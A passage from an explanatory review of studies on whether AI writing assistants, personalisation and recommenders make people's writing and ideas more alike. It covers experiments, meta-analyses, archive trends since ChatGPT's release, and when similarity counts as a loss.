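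In simulations with 100 authors who differed in how much they conformed, the average distance between styles began at about 0.175. It settled at 0.057 without personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation. At two thirds of full personalisation ($\rho = 2/3$), it settled at about 0.095, so only about a third of the lost variety was restored. Because all the assistants started with the same style, variety dipped in the first few rounds before partly recovering.

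Thejaswi and colleagues measure only variety between authors, but their equations also imply that personalisation can narrow each author's own range. Suppose that one of two authors joins clauses only with dashes and the other only with semicolons, and that $\lambda = 0.5$. Without personalisation, the first ends up using 75% dashes and 25% semicolons, and the second does the reverse. They become more alike, but the effective number of ways each joins clauses rises from 1 to about 1.8. Full personalisation brings that number back to 1.

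The recovery depends on the assumption that authors never lose their preferred style. If years of assisted writing changed what Omar likes, a fully personalised assistant would preserve his new taste. The model also includes only conformity to the assistant, although the researchers suggest that some of the pressure to conform comes from reviewers and institutions that reward a standard style. Personalising the assistant would not change those rewards. Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit the model to real writing, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of its effect.

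### Marketing campaigns

The most direct experiment on personalisation and variety is by Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*. They asked 331 Americans with experience in marketing, design or product work to write a marketing campaign for an invented company that sells lab-grown meat. Everyone could use GPT-4o. For 114 people, the assistant had a profile of them based on personality and creativity tests and an interview about how they worked. Another 116 had an assistant with no profile, and 101 had one with another participant's profile.

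A language model rated the campaigns written with the matching profile about 0.6 points higher for quality on a ten-point scale than those written with no profile. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human professionals on a sample of 100 campaigns. The researchers measured what they call creativity by extracting short themes from each campaign, such as "ethical marketing", and calculating how far their embeddings were from the average of all campaigns.

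| Who wrote the campaign | Average distance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.8 |
| Person with an unpersonalised assistant | 53.7 |
| Person with an assistant personalised to them | 52.3 |
| Person with an assistant personalised to someone else | 56.5 |

Involving a person made a large difference, but personalisation made no detectable difference, since the three scores for people are within the margin of error of each other. Kelley and colleagues nevertheless interpret personalisation as a counter to homogenisation, because the matching profile raised the distance score by 20.5 points in the top third of campaigns by quality rating.

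This result is weaker evidence than the overall averages. The researchers assigned people to assistants at random, but personalisation affected the ratings and therefore which campaigns were in the top third. Something must also have offset the gain, because the overall average didn't rise. The other campaigns may have become more alike, or personalisation may have moved more campaigns into the top group, where campaigns tended to be less distinctive.

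A stranger's profile also raised the score in the top third, by 15.5 points. That was most of the benefit, so the benefit probably didn't come mainly from knowing the user. More likely, any detailed profile moves the model away from its usual answer, and different profiles move it in different directions. That could still increase variety between users, but it would not mean that the campaigns expressed more of what their writers had in mind.

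Distance from the average is also an imperfect measure of variety. If every personalised campaign had used the same unusual idea, all of them would have scored well despite being nearly identical.

People with the matching profile sent about two fewer messages to the assistant than those with no profile, and their finished campaigns were about as long. They may have had to explain less to get what they wanted, or they may have worked out less of what they wanted for themselves.

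### A tool that learns how someone writes email

Some tools ask users about their style instead of inferring it. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one for delicate emails, such as turning down a friend's request for free work. In early interviews, one person complained that chatbots always open with "I hope this message finds you well", which the interviewee replaces every time with their own greeting.

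PersonaMail first prompts the writer for details such as how well they know the recipient and which of them has more authority. The writer can choose from suggested answers or type their own, and after finishing the email can save their answers for similar recipients. When the writer edits a draft, PersonaMail also prompts them for a reason, stores it with the old and new wording, and suggests the same kind of change in later emails.

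Sixteen people wrote one email with Google's Gemini chatbot and then three with PersonaMail. They rated PersonaMail's first draft 5.8 out of 7 and Gemini's 4.3. The first PersonaMail email took about 18 minutes, compared with 15 for the Gemini email, because people considered around 11 aspects of the situation instead of three. With saved settings, later emails took about nine minutes. Everyone used Gemini first, and the three PersonaMail tasks were similar, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

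Yao and colleagues argue that saved strategies reduce the risk of homogenisation, but they report no comparison of different people's emails. The answers people type themselves and the edits they save could add something individual, but the suggested answers come from the same list of factors for everyone.

The first email required a lot of deliberate expression, and participants said the questions made them consider things they would otherwise have missed. In later emails they changed fewer than two of the saved settings on average, and one said that by the third email they increasingly trusted the system to be accurate. Someone who uses the same saved settings to refuse every friend may write emails that are very similar to each other, even if they all sound like that person.

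### Do recommenders narrow what one person sees?

Recommender systems, which choose songs, products or videos for each user, have personalised people's choices for much longer than chatbots have. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, everyone saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. One group's suggestions were based on each person's music history, while the other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

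Personalised suggestions led people to play 29% more podcasts. Among those who played any, the average entropy of the categories each person listened to was 11.5% lower with personalisation, while variety across listeners was 6% higher. As in the birthday example, each person sees less variety but people differ more from one another.

The fall in each person's variety may be partly an artefact. Personalisation led more people to try podcasts, and Holtz and colleagues estimate that these extra listeners played an average of only about 1.5 podcasts each. Someone who plays one podcast usually has little or no variety to measure. The researchers therefore caution that the fall in variety, unlike the rise in listening, is not a causal estimate.

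Other recommenders have had the opposite effect, like the assistant in the first section that gave ten writers the same five metaphors. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations maintained or increased each person's variety but reduced variety overall. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also describes a study of two systems that recommend what similar customers chose. Both broadened individual purchases but narrowed sales overall. At the furniture shop Wayfair, by contrast, recommendations increased the variety of total sales.

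The results probably differ because the studies compared different systems against different baselines. A recommender that relies on other customers' purchases can introduce someone to new products, but these may be the same bestsellers it recommends to everyone else. Spotify's personalised row replaced a list of popular podcasts, which already gave similar people the same suggestions. An ordinary chatbot resembles that list, so the Spotify result may be the better guide to what happens when a chatbot starts to personalise. But Spotify was drawing on a catalogue made by many different people, and a model that nearly always compares time to a river has less variety to offer its users.

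Theoretical papers also differ on where repeated personalisation leads. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that it replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) models recommenders mathematically and finds that each person's recommendations narrow and users also become more alike. This result depends on assumptions about how people favour what they already believe and influence each other through social networks. If those assumptions hold, personalisation could reduce variety both within each person's recommendations and between users.

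*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but acknowledges that a personalised model could trap people in filter bubbles, where they see mainly what confirms their views. It adds that a language model could have a stronger effect than a recommender system because it also analyses and summarises what people read.

### Do chatbots leave out useful suggestions?

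A chatbot given personal information about its user may omit suggestions that would have helped them. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) by combining 50 fictional users with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the suggestions that models gave to all the users, about 20, and marked which would be useful to each user. They then measured how many of the useful suggestions a model offered with and without the personal information. The table shows results for four of the 13 models.

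| Model | No personal information | With a profile | With memories of past chats | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 40% | 46% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 37% | 54% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 53% | 61% | 51% |

Every model offered fewer useful suggestions when it had a profile of the user. What the models left out depended on attributes such as gender, age and physical health, and the researchers say the omissions followed social stereotypes. Some of the variety that personalisation adds may therefore be between demographic groups. Two women of the same age could get similar lists that both differ from a man's, although each woman would have found some of the suggestions on his list useful.

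Asking a model to first consider whether the personal information was necessary helped only a little. For GPT-5.4 mini with a profile and memories, the share of useful suggestions rose from 39% to 45%, still far below the 87% without either.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis of 200 pairs of users and requests, Wang and colleagues estimated that a profile lowered the score by only 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Their measure also gives longer lists higher scores, but someone who wants advice on sleeping better may prefer four suitable suggestions over 15 that they have to sort through. The profiles were unusually complete, with ten attributes for every user, whereas a real assistant may have much less information.

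The test compares separate answers, so it can't show whether a chatbot's suggestions narrow as it collects information about someone. They could narrow if the chatbot stores its own guesses and later treats them as evidence, a risk illustrated by Coco's notes in the previous section.

### What happens over several days?

The effect of a short list of suggestions depends partly on who else the person asks. The Google DeepMind experiment provides some evidence about this, although it did not measure how varied the chatbots' answers were. In the experiment, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, the second group's had the description based on the questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information.

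People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, with no detectable difference between the groups. After the first day, those with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. The chatbot's memory can't explain this, because it had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have changed how it spoke. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire.

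By the end, people with the memory-based or ordinary chatbot were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no decline for friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a file of survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. If the decline lasts and people ask others less often, they will hear fewer points of view, even if the chatbot's advice is varied.

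The researchers also counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages, which rose over the five days in every group and fastest with the memory-based chatbot. The average over the study was 3.3 with the memory-based chatbot and 3.0 with the chatbot without personal information, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the memory-based chatbot did not report more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed they were telling it more. Like Omar's saucepan, some of those details could lead the chatbot to say something it wouldn't say to anyone else.

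## Does work made with AI become more alike across people?

Even if a chatbot gives everyone similar answers, people may discard or rewrite them. Researchers study how much of the similarity remains in the finished work by running experiments in which some people use AI and others work alone, or by comparing texts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Experiments isolate the effect of AI better, but the text comparisons show what happens when people choose their own tasks and tools.

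### Stories, essays and brainstorming

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on a randomly assigned topic. One group wrote without AI help, a second could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Of the 100 people who could ask for one idea, 82 did, and 93 of the 98 who could ask for up to five requested at least one.

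Another 600 people, who did not know which writers had access to AI, then rated six stories each for novelty and usefulness. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. The table compares the stories by writers who had access to AI with those that people wrote alone.

| Ideas on offer | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) |
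|---|---|---|---|
| One | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

The improvement in quality came mostly from less creative writers. Before the task, everyone had listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, a common test of creativity. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and brought their stories level with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

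Doshi and Hauser measured similarity as the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. The scores of stories written alone spanned 8.1 points, so an increase of 0.87 is about 11% of that range. A reader comparing two stories would probably not notice the increase. The 0.87 figure includes 18 people who could have asked for an idea but never did. If having the option had no effect on them, the increase for those who used it was about 1.06 points.

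The writers seem to have kept part of what GPT-4 suggested. Their stories were about 5% more similar to its ideas than stories written alone were to ideas on the same topic. Five ideas improved quality more than one did, but similarity increased by amounts too close to show that a wider choice preserved more variety.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they and their colleagues report the same pattern in other tasks, including humorous captions and collaborative storytelling. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) studied brainstorming by 36 people in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, and also found that different users' ideas were more alike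 with ChatGPT than with another tool for prompting ideas.

Whether AI makes people's writing more alike may depend on how developers trained the model. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike and reduced the variety of their words and content. GPT-3 caused no statistically significant reduction. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output, although the study could have missed a small effect of GPT-3.

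Most of the reduction in variety came from the text InstructGPT contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those of people who wrote without a model. But in *Reactive Writers*, suggestions also changed which topics people wrote about in their own words. The two results are compatible, because people can move to different topics without covering fewer of them overall.

If similarity comes mainly from the model's own text, it should increase as people let the model write more. These experiments used models from 2020 to 2023 that supplied story ideas or parts of an essay, whereas current assistants often draft the whole text. The effect could therefore be larger today, though newer models might also give more varied help. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that research on homogenisation has mostly studied particular models at one moment rather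 than tracking change over time.

Incentives could also affect how alike the work becomes. A novelist whose income depends on standing out, for example, may avoid a chatbot's first idea. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for creative stories, and *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes itself as the first experiment to vary incentives in this kind of work.

### The average effect

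de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. Many studies contributed several results from the same participants, so the researchers used a three-level model, which separates variation within studies from variation between them. Without such a model, a study that measured similarity in ten ways could count as ten independent studies.

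The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at $d = 0.334$, where

$$d = \frac{\text{mean similarity with AI} - \text{mean similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity}}$$

The average similarity score therefore rises by a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen score from the AI group is higher than one randomly chosen from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

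$d$ also depends on what researchers count as one score. Some score each pair of stories, while others average each story's similarity to all the rest. These averages vary less than scores for single pairs, so the same increase in similarity produces a larger $d$. A pooled $d$ is therefore a better guide to whether an effect exists than to how much variety people lose.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in more open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Users may rely more on a chatbot's suggestions when a problem restricts what counts as a good answer. The analysis found no strong evidence that the effect differed between open exercises, writing and visual art.

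De Rooij and Biskjaer also tested for publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. They found that this bias did not explain the effect, but such tests can easily miss bias with only 19 studies.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but it also examined how creative AI is and how creative people are when they use it, so its diversity estimate probably uses only some of those studies. The newer analysis focuses on homogenisation and includes research up to early 2026, so its smaller estimate is probably more reliable.

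Not every experiment finds that AI reduces diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed people example ideas before asking for one of their own. People who saw many ideas from ChatGPT together produced a more diverse set of ideas than those who saw only ideas from earlier participants. The result may differ from other studies because of the comparison group. People can also imitate other people's ideas, so replacing some of those ideas with a chatbot's may add variety that would not appear in a comparison with people who saw no examples.

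### After people stop using AI

People who have used AI may continue to produce similar ideas without it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 61 university students who did two creative tasks a day for a week. In one, they had three minutes to list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. In the other, they proposed ways to develop a product, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On days 2 to 6, half of the students had access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge.

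The researchers measured the average cosine similarity between students' answers.

| | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students who had it on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT improved the students' work while they had it, but most of the improvement disappeared when they lost access. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its usual level, although their statistical tables show two small advantages for the former ChatGPT users, in the usefulness of their solutions on day 7 and the novelty of their ideas on day 30. But the former users' work was still more alike after a month.

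The students may have learned from ChatGPT what kinds of answer to give, and then applied the same approach to the sponge. Some may also have kept using ChatGPT for other work during the month, so the difference on day 30 would partly reflect recent use. The researchers report that this difference was highly significant, but each group had only about 30 students, and similarity scores that involve the same student are not independent. The day-30 result also rests on a single short task.

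In their meta-analysis, de Rooij and Biskjaer found that similarity carried over to later tasks in the few studies that tested for it. According to Dolan, they call this evidence preliminary. Neither source can show whether the effect would fade over a longer period or grow with years of use.

### What happens when AI polishes a text

Many people write their own text and then ask a chatbot to improve it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied this use of AI and longer trends in public writing. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets.

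The rewriting experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post papers. People had written all of them before ChatGPT existed. Three models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, then rephrased each text or corrected its grammar. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared how much the scores varied before and after the models' changes.

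Variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Sourati and colleagues report significant reductions of 21% to 50%, though their results table also includes one of about 18%. The largest reduction came when Llama rephrased Reddit stories. But when Llama corrected the grammar of scientific abstracts, variance rose by 23%, an increase that was just short of significance in one statistical test and reliable in another. Whether polishing makes writing more uniform can therefore depend on the model and the request.

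The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning. In 87% of cases, the cosine similarity between the original and its rewrite was above 0.95. But small details can disappear without much effect on that score. In one example, a narrator describes leather bindings that hold their wrists and ankles to a wooden chair, while GPT-3.5's concise version mentions only "the straps binding me to the chair".

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. The researchers trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) on texts whose authors had known traits, including answers to psychological questionnaires. The table gives results for three traits. The $F_1$ score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds.

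| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

Rewriting removed about 85% of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing for age and about 36% for gender. When the classifiers misjudged rewritten text, they tended to label its authors as older, male or Democratic.

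These scores don't prove that rewriting removed the information about the writers. The researchers trained the classifiers on original texts and then applied them to rewritten ones, so a classifier may have failed because rewriting changed the form of the cues it had learned. Training new classifiers on rewritten texts would show how much of the information remains.

### Trends since the release of ChatGPT

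The rewriting experiment shows what would happen if everyone had a model rewrite their text. In practice, only some people do, and partial adoption can even increase variety. Suppose a share $p$ of writers use AI. If the writing of people without AI has mean complexity $\mu_h$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$, and that of AI users has mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, the variance of the whole collection is

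$$(1-p)\,\sigma_h^2 + p\,\sigma_a^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_a-\mu_h)^2$$

The last term arises because the two groups have different averages. Suppose AI cuts variance from 1 to 0.7 and raises average complexity by 1. The overall variance rises to 1.10 when half of all writers use AI, then falls to 0.70 when everyone does. An archive from the early years of adoption could therefore show more variety even if AI makes its users' writing more alike.

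Sourati and colleagues found declines in three archives: 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 arXiv abstracts and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites. The data start in 2018 and run to November 2024, or November 2023 for Patch. For every month, the researchers calculated the variance of writing complexity, $V_t$, and fitted the equation

$$V_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Time}_t + \beta_2\,\text{Onset}_t + \beta_3\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

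Here $\beta_1$ is the trend before ChatGPT, $\beta_2$ is any jump or drop at its launch, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend afterwards. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the equation doesn't explain. The method allows for the tendency of each month to resemble the one before.

| Archive | Trend before launch | Sudden change at launch | Trend after launch | Did earlier AI use help predict variance? |
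|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detected | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Began to fall | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Began to fall | No clear evidence |

Variety in the arXiv abstracts was already declining before ChatGPT launched, so comparing only the averages before and after would have counted part of that trend as an effect of ChatGPT. The equation separates the earlier trend from the change after launch, when the decline became almost three times as steep. It can't identify what caused the change, because anything else that altered writing from late 2022 onwards would also affect $\beta_3$.

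The sudden drop at Patch is hard to attribute to AI, because people take time to adopt a new tool. A change in what the site published could also have caused it. Sourati and colleagues describe both an immediate shock and a lasting effect, but only Patch shows the shock. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) states that AI use reduced the complexity of language, but the study found that complexity varied less from text to text, which can happen even when average complexity rises.

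The last column of the table comes from a Granger causality test. The researchers used a program called Binoculars to estimate the share of each month's texts that AI had written, $A_t$. They then tested whether past values of this share improved predictions of variance beyond what past variance could predict alone:

$$V_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k V_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k A_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

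If the model predicts significantly better with the $c_k$ terms, researchers say that AI use "Granger-causes" the change in variance. Despite its name, the test shows only that one series helps to predict the other. For example, if a website attracted writers who were more likely to use AI and later introduced stricter rules on style, AI use would predict the fall in variance without causing it.

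The test is also less reliable for Reddit than for arXiv. It used the previous five months of data for arXiv but the previous 20 for Reddit and Patch. Using 20 months gives the equation 40 coefficients for past values and leaves only 63 months of Reddit data in which to test the predictions. ChatGPT was public for just 24 of the 83 months in the Reddit data, so much of the supposed AI use comes from a period when few people could have used such a tool. For Patch, so little data remained after fitting the equation that the test could easily have missed a real link.

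Binoculars itself could create part of the association. Sourati and colleagues say its estimates of AI use are conservative because it is best at identifying text written almost entirely by AI and less reliable when people and AI share the writing. But if human writing became more standard for some other reason, the program might mistake more of it for AI writing. Measured AI use would then rise as variety fell, even if actual use stayed the same.

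### Scientific papers and admissions essays

*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by *Nature*, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more articles each, and the articles became more alike in both content and language.

The rise in output complicates the comparison. If AI allows some authors to publish twice as much, their work makes up more of the archive. Articles can then become more similar on average even if no author's writing changes. Following the same authors over time and giving each one equal weight would avoid this problem.

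Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, examined more than 627,000 arXiv papers and found that scientists' use of AI varied widely by field, gender, native language and career stage. An average trend can therefore combine a large change in one group with almost none in another.

Some of the convergence comes from a narrowing gap between native and non-native speakers of English. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) analysed more than a million arXiv abstracts and used the origin of authors' names to estimate whether English was their first language. After ChatGPT's release, the two groups became more alike in lexical diversity, the variety of words within a text. The language of non-native speakers also became more complex. Names are an imperfect guide to first language, so misclassification probably made the measured difference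 between the groups smaller than the real one.

This convergence doesn't necessarily mean that scientists have fewer ideas. A researcher who used to write in simple English may now describe the same experiment with a wider vocabulary. Each paper's language can become richer even as papers become more alike.

Admissions essays offer some evidence that people's ideas have become more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Karouzos and colleagues found the same combination in stories that Olmo 3 wrote after post-training.

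The increase in similarity is notable because college applicants write about themselves and have a strong reason to stand out. But different people apply each year, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate a change in who applies from a change in how applicants write.

### Words that AI prefers in 34 languages

Researchers can also track words that chatbots use unusually often. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, did this for online news. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each and had it write the rest. Comparing the model's endings with the originals shows which words the model uses more often in the same context.

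Juzek looked at 12 words or symbols of each ending and calculated the share of endings that contained a given word. The log prevalence ratio compares the model's share, $\ell_M(w)$, with the human share, $\ell_H(w)$:

$$\text{LPR}(w) = \ln\frac{\ell_M(w)}{\ell_H(w)}$$

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings but only 16 of the human ones. Its score of 5.75 means the model used it about 300 times as often as people did. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words most characteristic of the model in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for importance were among them in 20.

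Juzek then took the 20 highest-scoring words in each language and tracked how often they appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. The average change was a 15.1% increase, compared with a 4.5% fall for words that the model and people used equally often. Frequency rose 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

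The archive goes back to 2012 for ten languages. Some of the favoured words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, but the increase was faster after 2022. AI may therefore have strengthened existing fashions instead of starting new ones. The sources in the archive also change from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this because the data don't include the source of each sentence.

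The results are better evidence that AI influenced news writing than that news became less varied. When a rare word becomes more common, word frequencies can become more even, which raises the effective number of words. Juzek cautions that the findings do not imply that languages are becoming more similar overall. Juzek also cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues (2025) that found more vocabulary typical of language models but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

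### Shared topics and hidden AI use

News and research can also become more similar because people write about the same subjects. After ChatGPT's release, many computer scientists began to study language models. Their papers would share more terms and ideas even if they had written every word themselves. Measures of writing complexity depend less on topic, but some subjects still require longer words and sentences. Doshi and Hauser avoided this problem by assigning topics at random, which is one reason their much smaller study gives better evidence about cause.

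Experiments have a different weakness: people in the group without AI may use it secretly, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of their crowd workers. Secret use makes the two groups more alike, which reduces the measured effect. If a fifth of the group without AI used it, and the effect grew in proportion to the number of users, a true effect of 0.42 standard deviations would appear as 0.33, about the average in de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis. The students in Liu and colleagues' study did their first week of tasks in a laboratory, where secret use is harder, but answered the day-30 questions in a follow-up survey.

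## When is similarity a loss, and for whom?

People's work tends to become somewhat more alike when they use AI, but this is a loss only if the missing differences were worth having. For example, nobody loses anything when everyone who asks a chatbot to multiply 17 by 24 gets 408.

### What should vary depends on the task

The table compares five requests that many people might send to the same chatbot.

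| Request | What should stay the same | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | The answer | At most, the explanation |
| How much of this medicine should I take? | The dose for patients alike in every relevant way | The dose for patients who differ in age, weight or other medicines |
| Write a poem for my mother | The occasion | Images, form and tone |
| Should 16-year-olds vote? | The facts and a fair account of the main positions | The views within each answer |
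| Suggest some business ideas | Whether the ideas could work | The ideas, both within a list and between people |

A chatbot can write different poems for the same request without needing a reason, but the drug dose it recommends should vary only with the patient. If users ask about the voting age, it could produce variety by arguing for a random side each time. The answers would balance out overall, but each user would read only one side. It would be better to give every user the main positions, so that the answers are similar to each other but each contains a range of views.

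The value of a business idea also depends on which ideas other people get. Suppose ten people in a small town each ask an assistant for one. Bakeries there would earn $100,000 a year in total, however many opened, and nine other businesses would earn $60,000 each. If only one of the ten asks, a bakery is the best suggestion. But if all ten open bakeries, they earn $10,000 each, whereas with ten different businesses they would average $64,000. Poems don't compete like this. A mother can enjoy her poem just as much if a stranger's mother has a similar one, though that may change if the two compare them.

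Dhingra sorts tasks by their goal, which determines whether variety is a fault:

- If the goal is accuracy, variety is a fault because some of the answers must be wrong ("madness").
- If the goal is to be useful or engaging, as in brainstorming, variety is valuable ("magic").
- If the goal is to represent people and cultures fairly, sameness is a fault ("sin").
- If the goal is safety, sameness is valuable, since a model should refuse to help build a weapon however someone words the request ("heaven").

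One request can involve several goals. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts and safe doses as everyone else, but also a range of treatments to consider. These goals can conflict. Dhingra cites research in which leaving out a patient's age and race avoided stereotypes but made diagnoses less accurate. Dhingra acknowledges that the framework identifies such conflicts but doesn't settle them.

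### The case for concern

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that language models could narrow how people write, what they believe and how they reason. It is an opinion paper that draws on many other studies, so some of its claims have more evidence than others.

One claim is that people's language reflects their identity. In personal essays, for example, extroverts use more words about family and other people. The rewriting experiment in the previous section found that polishing a text with AI weakens some of these signals. Sourati and colleagues add that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may repeat themselves and leave out words such as "the", so an assistant that tidies their writing could hide early signs of the disease. The experiment measured the weaker signals, but this risk is conjecture.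 Models also preserve some personal markers, and researchers still need to find out why, according to Nature Asia (2026).

Another claim is that groups reason better when their members differ. Sourati and colleagues write that such groups consistently outperform groups of the ablest individuals. The work they cite, by Hong and Page, is a mathematical model that supports a weaker claim, that diverse groups can do better. For numerical estimates, an identity shows exactly when differences help. If $n$ people make guesses $s_i$ with average $\bar s$, and the true value is $\theta$, then

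$$\underbrace{(\bar s-\theta)^2}_{\text{group's error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2}_{\text{average individual error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}_{\text{spread of guesses}}$$

Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and five people guess 85, 90, 100, 115 and 120. Their squared errors average 190 and the variance of their guesses is 186, so the group's average guess, 102, has a squared error of 4. Now suppose they all adopt a chatbot's answer of 110. The average individual squared error falls to 100, but the variance falls to zero, so the group's squared error rises to 100. If the chatbot had said 101, the group would have become more accurate too. A varied group therefore has an advantage only when the shared source is less accurate than the group's average.

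Sourati and colleagues report that when language models stand in for a crowd, their answers lack the variety that makes crowds accurate. In another experiment they cite, GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule. Reasoning step by step made it four times slower to learn the correct labels, because it overlooked the exceptions. These results are about models, and the further claim that people who rely on models will come to reason alike is mostly conjecture. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on reasoning among their open questions and say that few studies follow people over time.

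They also argue that models' defaults lean towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In one test, GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of people in WEIRD societies. But asking a model to speak for a particular group can produce a caricature. For example, when asked for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, one model began by saying that it might not be able to see the border.

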